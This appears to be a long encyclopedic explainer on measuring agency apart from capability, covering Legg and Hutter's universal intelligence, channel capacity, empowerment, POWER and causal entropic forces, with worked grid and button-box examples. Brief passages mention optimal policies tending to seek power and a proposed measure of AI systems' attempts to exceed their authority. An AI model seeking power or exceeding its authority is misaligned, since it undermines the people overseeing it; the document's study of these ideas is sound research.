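# Measuring agency separately from capability

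## What agency and capability mean, and how two measures can come apart

Agency is the property of being something that acts. Capability, also called competence, is how well a system can perform across tasks when it tries. The two usually go together in people, and everyday talk about artificial intelligence often treats them as one. Some researchers in AI, artificial life and neuroscience have tried to measure agency by itself. Their formulas variously measure how many futures a system's actions could bring about, how far the system determines its own states, or how well a goal explains its behaviour. Whether any of these quantities differs from capability depends partly on how the terms are defined and partly on experimental results.

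A bacterium and a phone's route planner give reason to suspect that agency and capability differ. The bacterium keeps itself alive by taking in food, repairing its membrane and swimming away from poisons, yet it would fail almost any test of skill an engineer could set. The route planner finds a faster way across a city than any driver would, but it only displays the route, and a person has to drive it.

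The same planner could also be built into a car that drives the route. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, counts both as intelligent systems, since such a system may either change its surroundings or recommend how to change them. Writers on AI safety call the kind that recommends "tool AI" and the kind that acts "agent AI". The hope of keeping a very capable AI as a tool depends on capability and agency being separable in some sense.

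Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor ranks low on this profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, does not usually count as an agent, because it takes no action beyond predicting. But Chai and Railton do not expect agency and intelligence to be deeply separate, because they argue that the two had to evolve together, since acting produces the feedback from which a system learns. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. This argument concerns how capable systems develop, so it could be right even if some finished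 systems, such as AlphaFold, have a great deal of capability and very little agency.

### Capability as expected reward

In the standard formal model, an environment sends an observation to an agent, the agent responds with an action, and the loop repeats. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this loop to define machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In their version, each observation comes with a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each possible action given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, likewise gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. Because the rewards come from the environment, a complete description of μ also defines the task.

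Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. A player guesses how many heads two 50-cent coins will show, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the policy "always guess one" earns 50 cents a round on average, while always guessing zero or two earns 25. If the coins might be biased, a better policy is to keep count of the results and adjust the guesses.

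The expected return, V(π, μ), is the total reward that policy π collects in environment μ, averaged over all possible chance outcomes. Which agent has the higher total can depend on when counting stops. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how early reward is weighted against late reward.

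Their measure then adds up the expected returns over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the policy π. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards meet the limit. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of program, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much. Simple environments therefore dominate the sum, which is how Legg and Hutter reward agents that prefer simple explanations.

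IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. Its expected return at chess is high, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to high reward would score higher than both Deep Blue and the route planner. The planner is therefore "capable" only in the narrow sense of having a high V in one chosen μ. Experiments can use this narrow sense but not the full measure, because the full measure depends on K, which no algorithm computes exactly.

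The formula's weights have been criticized. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, concede that the choice of reference computer, which determines program length, can change how agents rank, especially simple ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that motivates the weights. Neither criticism affects Υ's usefulness here, because with any other weights it would still be an average of rewards and so would measure only capability.

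Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, does not depend on how an agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up ready-made answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that if such a table earned a high Υ, they would not care that it was a table. The measure also does not cover where goals come from, since the reward arrives from outside the agent. They allow that something might be intelligent without having any objective, but set the case aside because such intelligence would be "unobservable". Their framework counts anything that turns a history into an action as an agent, including a program that prints the digits of a square root whatever it observes, and it does not treat some agents as more agentic than others.

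In one of their examples, an elaborate environment pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same expected return. The agent's actions might rearrange the whole environment or have no effect on it, and V would be the same either way.

### Influence measured in bits

Information theory supplies a way to register it. Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) defined the entropy of an uncertain outcome X as

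H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible result x. Entropy is zero when one result is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when n results are equally likely. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X, and Shannon showed that it never exceeds H(Y). The gap between them is the mutual information:

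I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits an observer learns about Y by knowing X. If X is an action and Y is what happens afterwards, I(X;Y) measures how much the action affects what happens. Its value depends on how often the agent takes each action. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve.

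A box has two buttons. The left one should light a lamp and the right one should start a fan, but each produces the other's effect 10% of the time. After either press, the remaining uncertainty about the effect is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. If a person presses the buttons equally often, the two effects are equally likely and their entropy is 1 bit. The mutual information between press and effect is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. No other pressing frequencies give more, because two possible effects have at most 1 bit of entropy, so the capacity is 0.531 bits. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives the same figure, rounded to 0.53, for a telephone line or disk drive that flips one bit in ten.

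Suppose the person only ever wants the lamp. The best policy is to press left every time, which succeeds 90% of the time. The mutual information between presses and effects is then zero because the presses never vary, but the box's capacity is still 0.531 bits. If the wires are swapped, anyone who trusts the labels fails 90% of the time, but the capacity stays the same because it doesn't depend on which effect the person wants. If the buttons did the wrong thing every time, the capacity would rise to one bit.

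Several measures of agency start from this property. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), for instance, measures agency as the channel capacity between a system's available action sequences and the later states of its surroundings. A system with only one available action scores zero, even if it appears very active.

### Three senses of coming apart

Channel capacity and expected return are separate by definition: the formula for capacity contains no reward and no task. Other proposals achieve the same separation without channel capacity. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, sort systems by how they transform their inputs. Class I systems have no memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules as a result of their own activity. Only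 Class III meets what they regard as a necessary condition for agency, and performance plays no part in the sorting. (The sorting has its own troubles. The paper lists on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, although bang-bang is simply the engineers' name for on/off control.)

Applied work is often less careful to separate agency from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reproduces a scale of "agentic capabilities" that runs from tool use through planning and adaptability to groundedness, with a minimum performance threshold for each level. A system that plans badly therefore has less agency by definition, so no experiment using this scale could show that agency and capability differ. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues against reducing agency to a single task score and proposes separate measures for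 behaviors such as a system's attempts to exceed its authority.

Two measures can have separate definitions and still rank things in the same order. The formula for the perimeter of a square does not mention area, but ranking squares by perimeter also ranks them by area. The same is true of the button box. Suppose the error rate f is between 0 and one half, and the task is to produce whichever effect a person asks for. The best achievable success rate is 1 − f and the capacity is 1 − H₂(f), where H₂(f) is the entropy of an event with probability f. Both fall as f rises, so capacity ranks these boxes in exactly the same order as success rate, even though its definition does not include a task.

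A definition can allow agency and intelligence to separate in only one direction. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on predictions, and intelligence as that capacity plus learning from interaction, monitoring how well the learning works and adapting when it fails. The paper concludes that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence. Intelligence without agency, which an advocate of tool AI needs, is impossible under these definitions. This does not rule out highly capable tools, because "intelligence" in the paper's sense is not the same thing as performing well.

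A double dissociation is a finding about actual systems in which one scores high on measure A and low on measure B, while another scores low on A and high on B. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* sets out a short proof that a double dissociation rules out a single underlying quantity driving both measures, provided that neither measure ever falls when the quantity rises. The first system's higher score on A would mean it has more of the quantity than the second, but the second system's higher score on B would mean the opposite.

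A second box provides such a case. It has four buttons, each of which reliably sounds a different note, but no lamp or fan. Its capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, against 0.531 for the first box, and its success rate at lamps and fans is zero, against 90%. But this result depends on the choice of task. If the task were to play tunes, the four-button box would score higher on both measures. The same objection applies to the bacterium and the route planner. They look like a double dissociation if capability means finding routes, but on Υ the planner would also score very poorly.

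A double dissociation also does not show that two separate mechanisms are at work. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a body of research in which artificial neural networks produced double dissociations when damaged, even though they had no separable components. Similarly, an AI system with high capability and low agency proves that the combination exists, but not that an engineer could remove the agency from an existing system and leave its capability intact.

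Two measures diverge statistically when one varies among systems that score the same on the other. Kagan and colleagues cite simulated agents that seek to pass through as many different states and actions as possible. These can perform as well as agents built to maximise reward, while their behaviour varies much more. But equal scores are weaker evidence than they look, because both measures may still depend on a single quantity, p. The proof about double dissociation allows a measure to stay flat while p rises. A test that is too easy has this effect because every system above some level gets full marks, even if those systems differ in p. A harder test might then rank them in the same order as the agency measure. Variation at equal performance is therefore strongest as evidence when the shared score is well below the ceiling and the test can detect small differences.

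Two measures can correlate strongly and still show a double dissociation, where some cases score high on the first and low on the second, and others do the reverse. *Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* reports on 30 patients with damage to a nerve tract used in language. Their scores for naming pictures and for repeating words correlated at 0.73, so a linear fit on one score accounts for about 53% of the variation in the other. Yet one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while another named 28% and repeated every word. Agency and capability could be related in the same way, rising together across most systems while a few score high on one and low on the other.

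## Empowerment: how much an agent's actions could change what it later senses

Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it senses some steps later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005), while looking for a quantity that could guide an animal or a robot with no particular task. They noticed that very different advantages all come from having more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and travel further, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and a player of the board game Othello does better on average with more legal moves.

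The simplest way to measure options would be to count the available actions, but the count misleads when several actions have the same result, or when one action has several possible results. Klyubin and colleagues used mutual information instead. Suppose the agent picks a sequence of n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, carries it out without checking its sensors on the way, and then takes one sensor reading, S. Its n-step empowerment is

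E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; S)

where the maximum runs over every way of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. The result is in bits, and it is zero if no sequence makes any difference to the reading.

The channel ends at the agent's own sensor by design. If a patient can make a neuron fire but never perceives any effect of this, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe the firing. Some later work ends the channel at the state of the world instead, which is equivalent when the agent can sense the whole state.

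### Counting outcomes on a grid

Without noise, each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, so the mutual information equals the entropy of S. This entropy is highest when every reachable reading is equally likely. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can bring about, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their survey, *Empowerment*.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, another 2005 paper by Klyubin and his co-authors, calculates empowerment for an agent on a square grid. The agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and it senses its own position. On an unlimited grid it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares in n steps. That is 13 squares for two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In the corner of a room, where a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was, it can reach only 6 squares in two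 steps, and its empowerment falls to 2.58 bits. In a locked cell the size of one square, the agent still has five actions and 25 two-step sequences, but they all end in the same place, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

| Starting place | Squares within reach | Mutual information if all 25 sequences are equally likely | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.54 bits | 3.70 bits |
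| Corner | 6 | 2.11 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Locked cell | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The two right-hand columns differ because more sequences lead to some squares than to others. On the open floor, five of the 25 sequences end on the starting square (staying put twice, or going out and back in any of four directions), while only one leads to each of the four farthest squares. An agent that chose among the sequences at random would therefore end on some squares more often than others. The agent reaches the maximum by choosing sequences so that it has a 1/13 probability of ending on each of the 13 squares.

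### When outcomes are noisy

With noise, counting no longer works, because one sequence can lead to several readings and different sequences can share some of them. Researchers then usually find the best probabilities with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Use those probabilities to work out p(s), the overall chance of each sensor reading.
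3. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]. This is large when the sequence produces readings that are otherwise rare, and zero when its readings match the overall mix.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d, which is the current estimate of the empowerment, stops changing.

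Adding a third button to the two-button box from the previous section shows how the steps work. The original lamp and fan buttons each do the wrong thing 10% of the time, and the new button sets off the lamp or the fan at random. With equal probabilities, d is 0.531 bits for each of the original buttons and zero for the new one, so the first estimate is two thirds of 0.531, or 0.354 bits. Step 4 then lowers the third button's probability from 33% to 26%. After ten rounds that probability is about 1%, and the estimate has risen to 0.524 bits, close to the 0.531 bits of the box without the third button.

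Skipping the maximisation and treating all actions as equally likely would save much computing, but Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give a case in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* where this shortcut fails badly. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses uniformly, the outcome is almost always the same, so the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The algorithm corrects this in one round. The rare outcome has a probability of 0.01, so the action that leads to it has a d of log₂ 100, and step 4 multiplies that action's probability by 100. After rescaling, the action has half of the total probability and the other 99 share the rest. The mutual information is now 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, which is correct for an agent with two distinguishable options.

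### Why an expert and a random walker have equal empowerment

The probabilities that the algorithm finds serve only to measure what the agent could do, and are not its policy. The agent with 100 actions need not choose the odd one half the time. Salge and his co-authors make this point in their survey, stressing that even an agent built to seek empowerment does not act on this distribution. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the procedure to removing the agent's controller and studying its body, the "empty shell" that is left.

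A random walker and an expert navigator with the same body in the same place therefore have the same empowerment. On the open floor, both have 3.70 bits, as does a robot whose program never lets it move. But their capabilities differ. If the task is to end up two squares north after two moves, the expert always succeeds, the random walker succeeds once in 25 attempts on average, and the motionless robot never succeeds.

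Empowerment can just as easily vary while skill stays the same. Moving the expert into the corner lowers its empowerment to 2.58 bits, below that of the random walker in the middle of the floor, but doesn't change its skill. This is formally a double dissociation, but it is uninformative because it only reflects where someone put the two agents. Comparing average empowerment over a long run would be fairer, but an expert can choose where to spend its time, so the average would partly measure its policy.

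The motionless robot also shows why empowerment is an awkward measure of agency. Most people would say that an agent has to do something, and this robot never will. Empowerment measures the opportunities that a body and its surroundings provide, whether or not the system uses them.

An expert can have more empowerment than a novice when researchers calculate it from what each agent knows. Suppose someone swaps the wires of the two-button box half the time. For a person who cannot tell whether the wires are swapped, either button is equally likely to set off the lamp or the fan, so the capacity is zero, while for a person who knows, it is 0.531 bits as before. The survey by Salge and colleagues gives the general rule that average empowerment computed with knowledge of the agent's situation is never lower than empowerment computed without it. Klyubin and colleagues tried this on a robot dog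 that tilted its head at random and measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. A book stood there part of the time, and taking account of whether it was there raised the robot's empowerment. Calculating empowerment from what an agent knows makes the measure less separate from capability, since knowing one's situation is part of being competent.

### Grading agency in a T-maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) rely on this effect of knowledge in *Active Inference*, which proposes empowerment as a way to grade the agency of AI systems. Their simulated agent is in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm, chosen at random, and an electric shock in the other. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once the agent enters an arm it can't leave, so it keeps seeing whatever it found there.

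At the start, the agent's one-step empowerment is 1 bit. It has three actions, but left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so their predicted results are identical and the agent has only two distinguishable options. After it visits the cue, it can predict a different observation for each action, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If it enters an arm first, every later action has the same result and its empowerment is zero.

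Wilson and colleagues treat these three values as intermediate, high and low agency. They conclude that as empowerment rises, people who govern AI systems will have to rely less on external constraints and more on shaping the systems' preferences. The maze study gives this conclusion little support because it did not test any ways of controlling an agent. The grades also describe moments in the maze more than kinds of agent, since the same agent has intermediate agency when it arrives and either high or low agency one move later.

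According to the paper, the result would be different under the agent's real policy. An agent that likes cheese always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese, so its choice at each point never varies and the mutual information is zero throughout. Other researchers call the mutual information under the agent's real policy "effective empowerment" and have measured it in language models.

### Horizon and sensors

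The T-maze result also depends on which observations count. A widely used software version of the maze combines the agent's position, its reward and the cue into 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to a different set of observations, and Wilson and colleagues found that empowerment was already at its maximum before the agent had learned anything. They designed a simpler maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about. That would make empowerment depend on the agent's goals, although its main attraction was that it didn't need them.

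Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors when there is a box on the grid. Klyubin and colleagues calculated that an agent on an empty floor has a five-step empowerment of log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can push and see raises this to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can't see the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it can still push the box just as well.

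The measure becomes useless when the sensors record too much. Suppose the agent on the grid keeps a record of its past actions, and the researcher counts that record as part of the final reading. All 25 two-step sequences then give different readings, and the agent has log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits of empowerment wherever it is, even in the locked cell.

A similar choice affects the route planner from the previous section. The planner has high empowerment if the channel ends at its screen, because it can display any of thousands of routes. If the channel ends at the car's position, its empowerment depends on how far the driver follows the advice. Tool AI thus scores low only if the researcher doesn't count its answers as outcomes, or if people don't act on them.

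Empowerment also depends on the horizon, the number of steps considered. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a room three squares wide has as much empowerment as one in an open field, because the walls are too far away to affect it. With a horizon of 100 steps in a maze of 100 squares, the agent can get anywhere from anywhere, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits at every point. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods": an agent with unlimited power and knowledge has no reason to prefer one situation to another. Long horizons also take more computation. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten.

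In continuous worlds, researchers must also choose how finely to distinguish outcomes. If an agent can apply slightly different forces and sense the results with perfect precision, every action has its own outcome and empowerment is always at its maximum. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to their simulations so that outcomes close together would count as the same. Too little noise leaves every state with nearly the same high score, and too much makes all actions look alike. They could choose the amount only by trial and error.

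Researchers can still compare two agents whose horizon, sensors and noise are the same. But a figure such as 3.70 bits has no meaning without those settings, and a ranking of very different systems may depend on them.

### Agents that seek empowerment

An agent can have empowerment without knowing anything about it, but it needs a model of its world to seek empowerment. It has to predict where each action would take it and what every sequence of further actions could achieve from there.

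Jung and colleagues tested such an agent on a simulated pole with a motor at one end. The pole started out hanging straight down, and the motor was too weak to lift it in one push, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up speed. At each step, the agent predicted the state that each of five possible forces would lead to. It then computed the three-step empowerment of each state from 125 action sequences and applied the force that led to the highest empowerment. Its instructions did not mention the upright position, yet it swung the pole up and kept it balanced. It behaved much like a controller that the researchers had optimised to raise the pole as fast as possible and hold it upright.

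Seeking options produced nearly the best possible performance in this task, partly because of the kind of task it was. Jung and colleagues expect the method to work when the aim is to avoid failures that a system can't recover from, such as a bicycle falling over, because a fallen bicycle has no options left. The method would do badly when the goal is in a place with few options. For example, an agent that seeks empowerment would stay away from a prize in the corner of a room.

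The researchers' knowledge also contributed. They had set the horizon for each task by finding the shortest one that achieved "the desired effect", so the goal influenced the settings even though it wasn't in the formula. They also gave the program an exact model of the pole in this first experiment. In a further experiment, the program had to learn its model from experience, using a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program treated actions with uncertain results as if they led to high empowerment, which made it more likely to try them. Such an agent's competence depends largely on its model, and an agent with a poor model could seek empowerment just as persistently but rarely achieve it.

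Agents that seek empowerment sometimes change their surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) placed one such agent in a world of movable blocks similar to the game Minecraft. It rearranged the blocks to give itself more options, and agents with different bodies produced different structures.

Other agents' actions can drown out the effects of an agent's own. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) treat this interference as noise in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. When they linked two simulated agents by a tendon and had each seek its own empowerment, agents of similar strength cooperated, while a stronger agent came to dominate a weaker one. So an agent's empowerment can fall because its neighbour has become stronger, even if its own body and skill haven't changed.

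### Empowerment and the power to reach goals

Another way to measure what an agent could do is by how well it could achieve various goals. Alexander Turner and co-authors did this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), with a measure called POWER. A state's POWER is roughly the reward an agent could collect from that state onwards, averaged over a large range of possible reward functions, if it followed the best policy for each one. The full definition leaves out the reward for the present state and rescales the rest. The paper proved that, in many environments, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to move towards states with more POWER.

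POWER, like empowerment, doesn't depend on the agent's actual policy. It uses the best policy for each goal instead, so the expert and the random walker again score the same. The two measures also often rank places the same way. Suppose someone picks one square of a 100-square room at random, and the agent wins a prize if it is standing there after two moves. With the best play, the agent wins 13% of the time if it starts in the open, 6% if it starts in a corner and 1% if it starts in a locked cell. Empowerment puts these places in the same order.

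Noise can make empowerment and POWER rank two machines in opposite orders. Suppose each machine can be asked for one of four sounds. The first produces two of them perfectly and cannot make the others. The second produces the requested sound 60% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other three. Averaged over the four goals, the best achievable success rate is 50% with the first machine and 60% with the second, so the second gives its user more of what POWER measures. But the first has a channel capacity of 1 bit and the second only 0.395 bits. Empowerment depends on how reliably different actions lead to different results, so the second machine's errors lower its empowerment even though it serves more goals.

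*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of measure can diverge. It compares empowerment with a measure that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed for the power of a person assisted by an AI system. The measure takes the probability that the person would reach each goal on a list if they tried, and combines these probabilities into one score. Unlike POWER, it uses a model of how the person really behaves, so a skilled person scores higher than a clumsy one.

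Their main theorem shows that a high score on this measure guarantees a minimum level of empowerment. If a person reliably gets whatever they aim for, someone who sees the outcome can work out the aim. That information can only have reached the outcome through the person's actions, so the channel from actions to outcomes must be able to carry it. A person who can reach any of N mutually exclusive goals with certainty has an empowerment of at least log₂ N bits, and the minimum is lower when success is less certain. For the two-button box, with the lamp and the fan as the goals, the minimum equals the box's capacity.

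Someone who can reach many different goals therefore cannot have very little empowerment. The theorem guarantees nothing for a single goal, since log₂ 1 is zero. A system could be excellent at one task with no empowerment, for example a machine that always lights the lamp for a user who only ever wants light.

The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. One is a board of seven switches unrelated to the person's four goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, giving eight options per step and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other interface lets the person reach all four goals but has only 13 distinguishable histories, so its empowerment is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. An assistant maximising the person's empowerment would choose the switches and leave every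 goal out of reach. Adding more switches can make the gap in empowerment arbitrarily large.

The researchers also tested less contrived settings by generating 50,000 random situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, and treating every outcome as a goal. They ranked the situations in groups of 50, once by empowerment and once by the minimum that the theorem derives from the person's power to reach goals. The two rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Treating every outcome as a goal favoured agreement, because it left no useless switches to inflate the empowerment.

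## Causal entropic forces: behaviour that keeps future paths open

An agent that seeks empowerment moves towards places where its actions would make more difference. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposed a related principle, formulated as a physical force that pushes a system towards states from which its future could unfold in more ways. The paper simulated the force's effect on particles, carts and discs. These systems were given no task or reward, yet some balanced a pole, used a tool or cooperated.

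### From entropy to a force

Physicists already knew of forces that come from entropy. A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more ways to lie crumpled than to lie straight, so random jostling tends to crumple them again. That force depends on how many arrangements the molecules could have at one moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced arrangements with paths, where a path is a full history of the system's positions and speeds from now until a time τ (tau) later. They defined the causal path entropy as

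S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

X is the system's present state and the starting point x(0) of every path. Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system follows a particular path x(t). The integral over Dx(t) adds up the contributions of all possible paths, and Boltzmann's constant, k_B, converts the result into the units physicists use. The formula applies Shannon's entropy to entire future paths.

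The force is then

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

with the right-hand side calculated at the present state, X₀. The gradient, ∇S_c, gives the direction in which the path entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises. T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how hard the force pushes for a given slope.

Suppose a particle on a line of five cells has to move left or right at every step, and can only move inwards from an end cell. If it chooses evenly between the moves open to it, its path entropy over two steps is as follows, in bits and without the physical constants:

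| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step paths | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Path entropy | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

The entropy rises by half a bit per cell towards the middle, so the force points inwards from both sides. (The second cell has 1.5 bits and not log₂ 3 = 1.58 because its three paths aren't equally likely. The particle takes the one that touches the end half the time.)

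Path entropy counts futures that arise by chance as well as those a system chooses. A leaf in a gusty wind has many possible futures, but it has no empowerment because it can't influence which one happens. The different futures in Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations also came from random kicks by the surroundings. High path entropy is therefore not a sign of agency. The system in their work looks like an agent because it moves towards states with higher path entropy.

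### What went into the simulations and what came out

The first simulation was much like the line of cells. A particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre, where it was farthest from the walls.

The second had a pole hanging from a cart. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer attribute this to how little energy it takes to swing an upright pole to any other angle. Spinning the pole continuously would also take it through every angle, but always in the same direction, leaving it fewer possible motions.

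The other two simulations were based on experiments with animals. In the first, a large disc represented the animal, a small disc lay nearby as a possible tool, and another small disc sat in a tube too narrow for the large one to enter. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and freed it. In the second, two discs in separate compartments each moved under its own force. They lined up and pushed down together on the two ends of a string, which pulled a third disc within reach.

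The researchers chose which objects the force acted on, its strength and its time horizon. Interesting behaviour appeared when the force was strong enough to do the task, such as lifting the pole, and the horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a half-circle. In the cooperation puzzle, they also chose masses and drag that made pulling together far more effective than pulling alone.

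The definition of the entropy also contributed to this behaviour, because it covers the paths of every object in the system, including those that the force doesn't act on. A disc trapped in a tube has fewer possible paths than a loose one, so freeing the disc raises S_c directly. The formula doesn't mention retrieving the disc, but doing so was a good way to increase S_c in this layout. Only the method emerged, namely which disc to hit first and when to push.

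### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argued that the force in these simulations should be zero. When a system's next state depends only on its present one, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its single steps, averaged over the states the system might be in at each step. In the 2013 simulations, the uncertainty in each step comes from random kicks that follow a bell curve, whose entropy depends on its width and not on where its centre is. If the kicks have the same spread everywhere, every step adds the same amount of entropy, and the total is the same from every starting state. The gradient of the entropy is therefore zero, and so is the force.

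A small change to the five cells has the same effect. Suppose the particle can try to move outwards from an end cell, but stays where it is when it does. Every cell then has two equally likely outcomes at each step, so there are four equally likely two-step paths from any cell. The entropy is 2 bits everywhere and the force disappears. The original rule produced a force only because the end cells had one exit instead of two.

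Walls that absorb the particle would bring the force back. If the particle vanishes when it steps off the end of the line, the two-step entropy is 1.5 bits in the end cells and 2 bits in the others. But the walls would then cause all of the behaviour. Kappen also points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer describe all their collisions as elastic, meaning objects bounce off without losing energy. A path that bounces is a mirror image of the path that would have continued through the wall, so bouncing doesn't change the entropy.

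Kappen also considered continuous time. As the time steps get shorter, the path entropy falls without limit, so it has no definite value. Relative entropy avoids this problem by measuring how far the path probabilities differ from those of a reference system with the same noise but different steady forces. Here it equals a standard measure of control effort, based on the squared difference between the two systems' steady forces divided by the size of the noise. Relative entropy can vary from place to place, so it could produce a force. But Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify a reference system, and the direction of the force would depend on it, so a researcher could bring a goal back in by choosing a particular one.

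Kappen allows that the tool and cooperation puzzles might escape the objection if some of the variables were hidden, because path entropy would then no longer be a simple sum over steps. But Wissner-Gross and Freer don't mention this condition, and they say they measure the diversity of paths over all of a system's variables. Hidden variables also wouldn't explain the box or the pole. The simulated objects did move as reported, so if Kappen is right, something other than the published formula with elastic walls moved them.

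Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, objected instead that the main equations had already appeared in Canessa's 2004 paper on particles that form an elastic body. The two sets of equations, which the comment shows side by side, do look alike. But Canessa's entropy is about which state a system is in, as in the rubber band, and the paper it criticises was new in using future paths.

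### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, kept the idea of many open futures but replaced the random kicks with an agent's own choices. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent follows the policy that maximises

V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ))]

Here s is the agent's starting state, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in the state it has reached at step t, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the world's response to that action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. α and β weight the action entropy and the response entropy separately. In most of the experiments β was zero, so only the action entropy counted.

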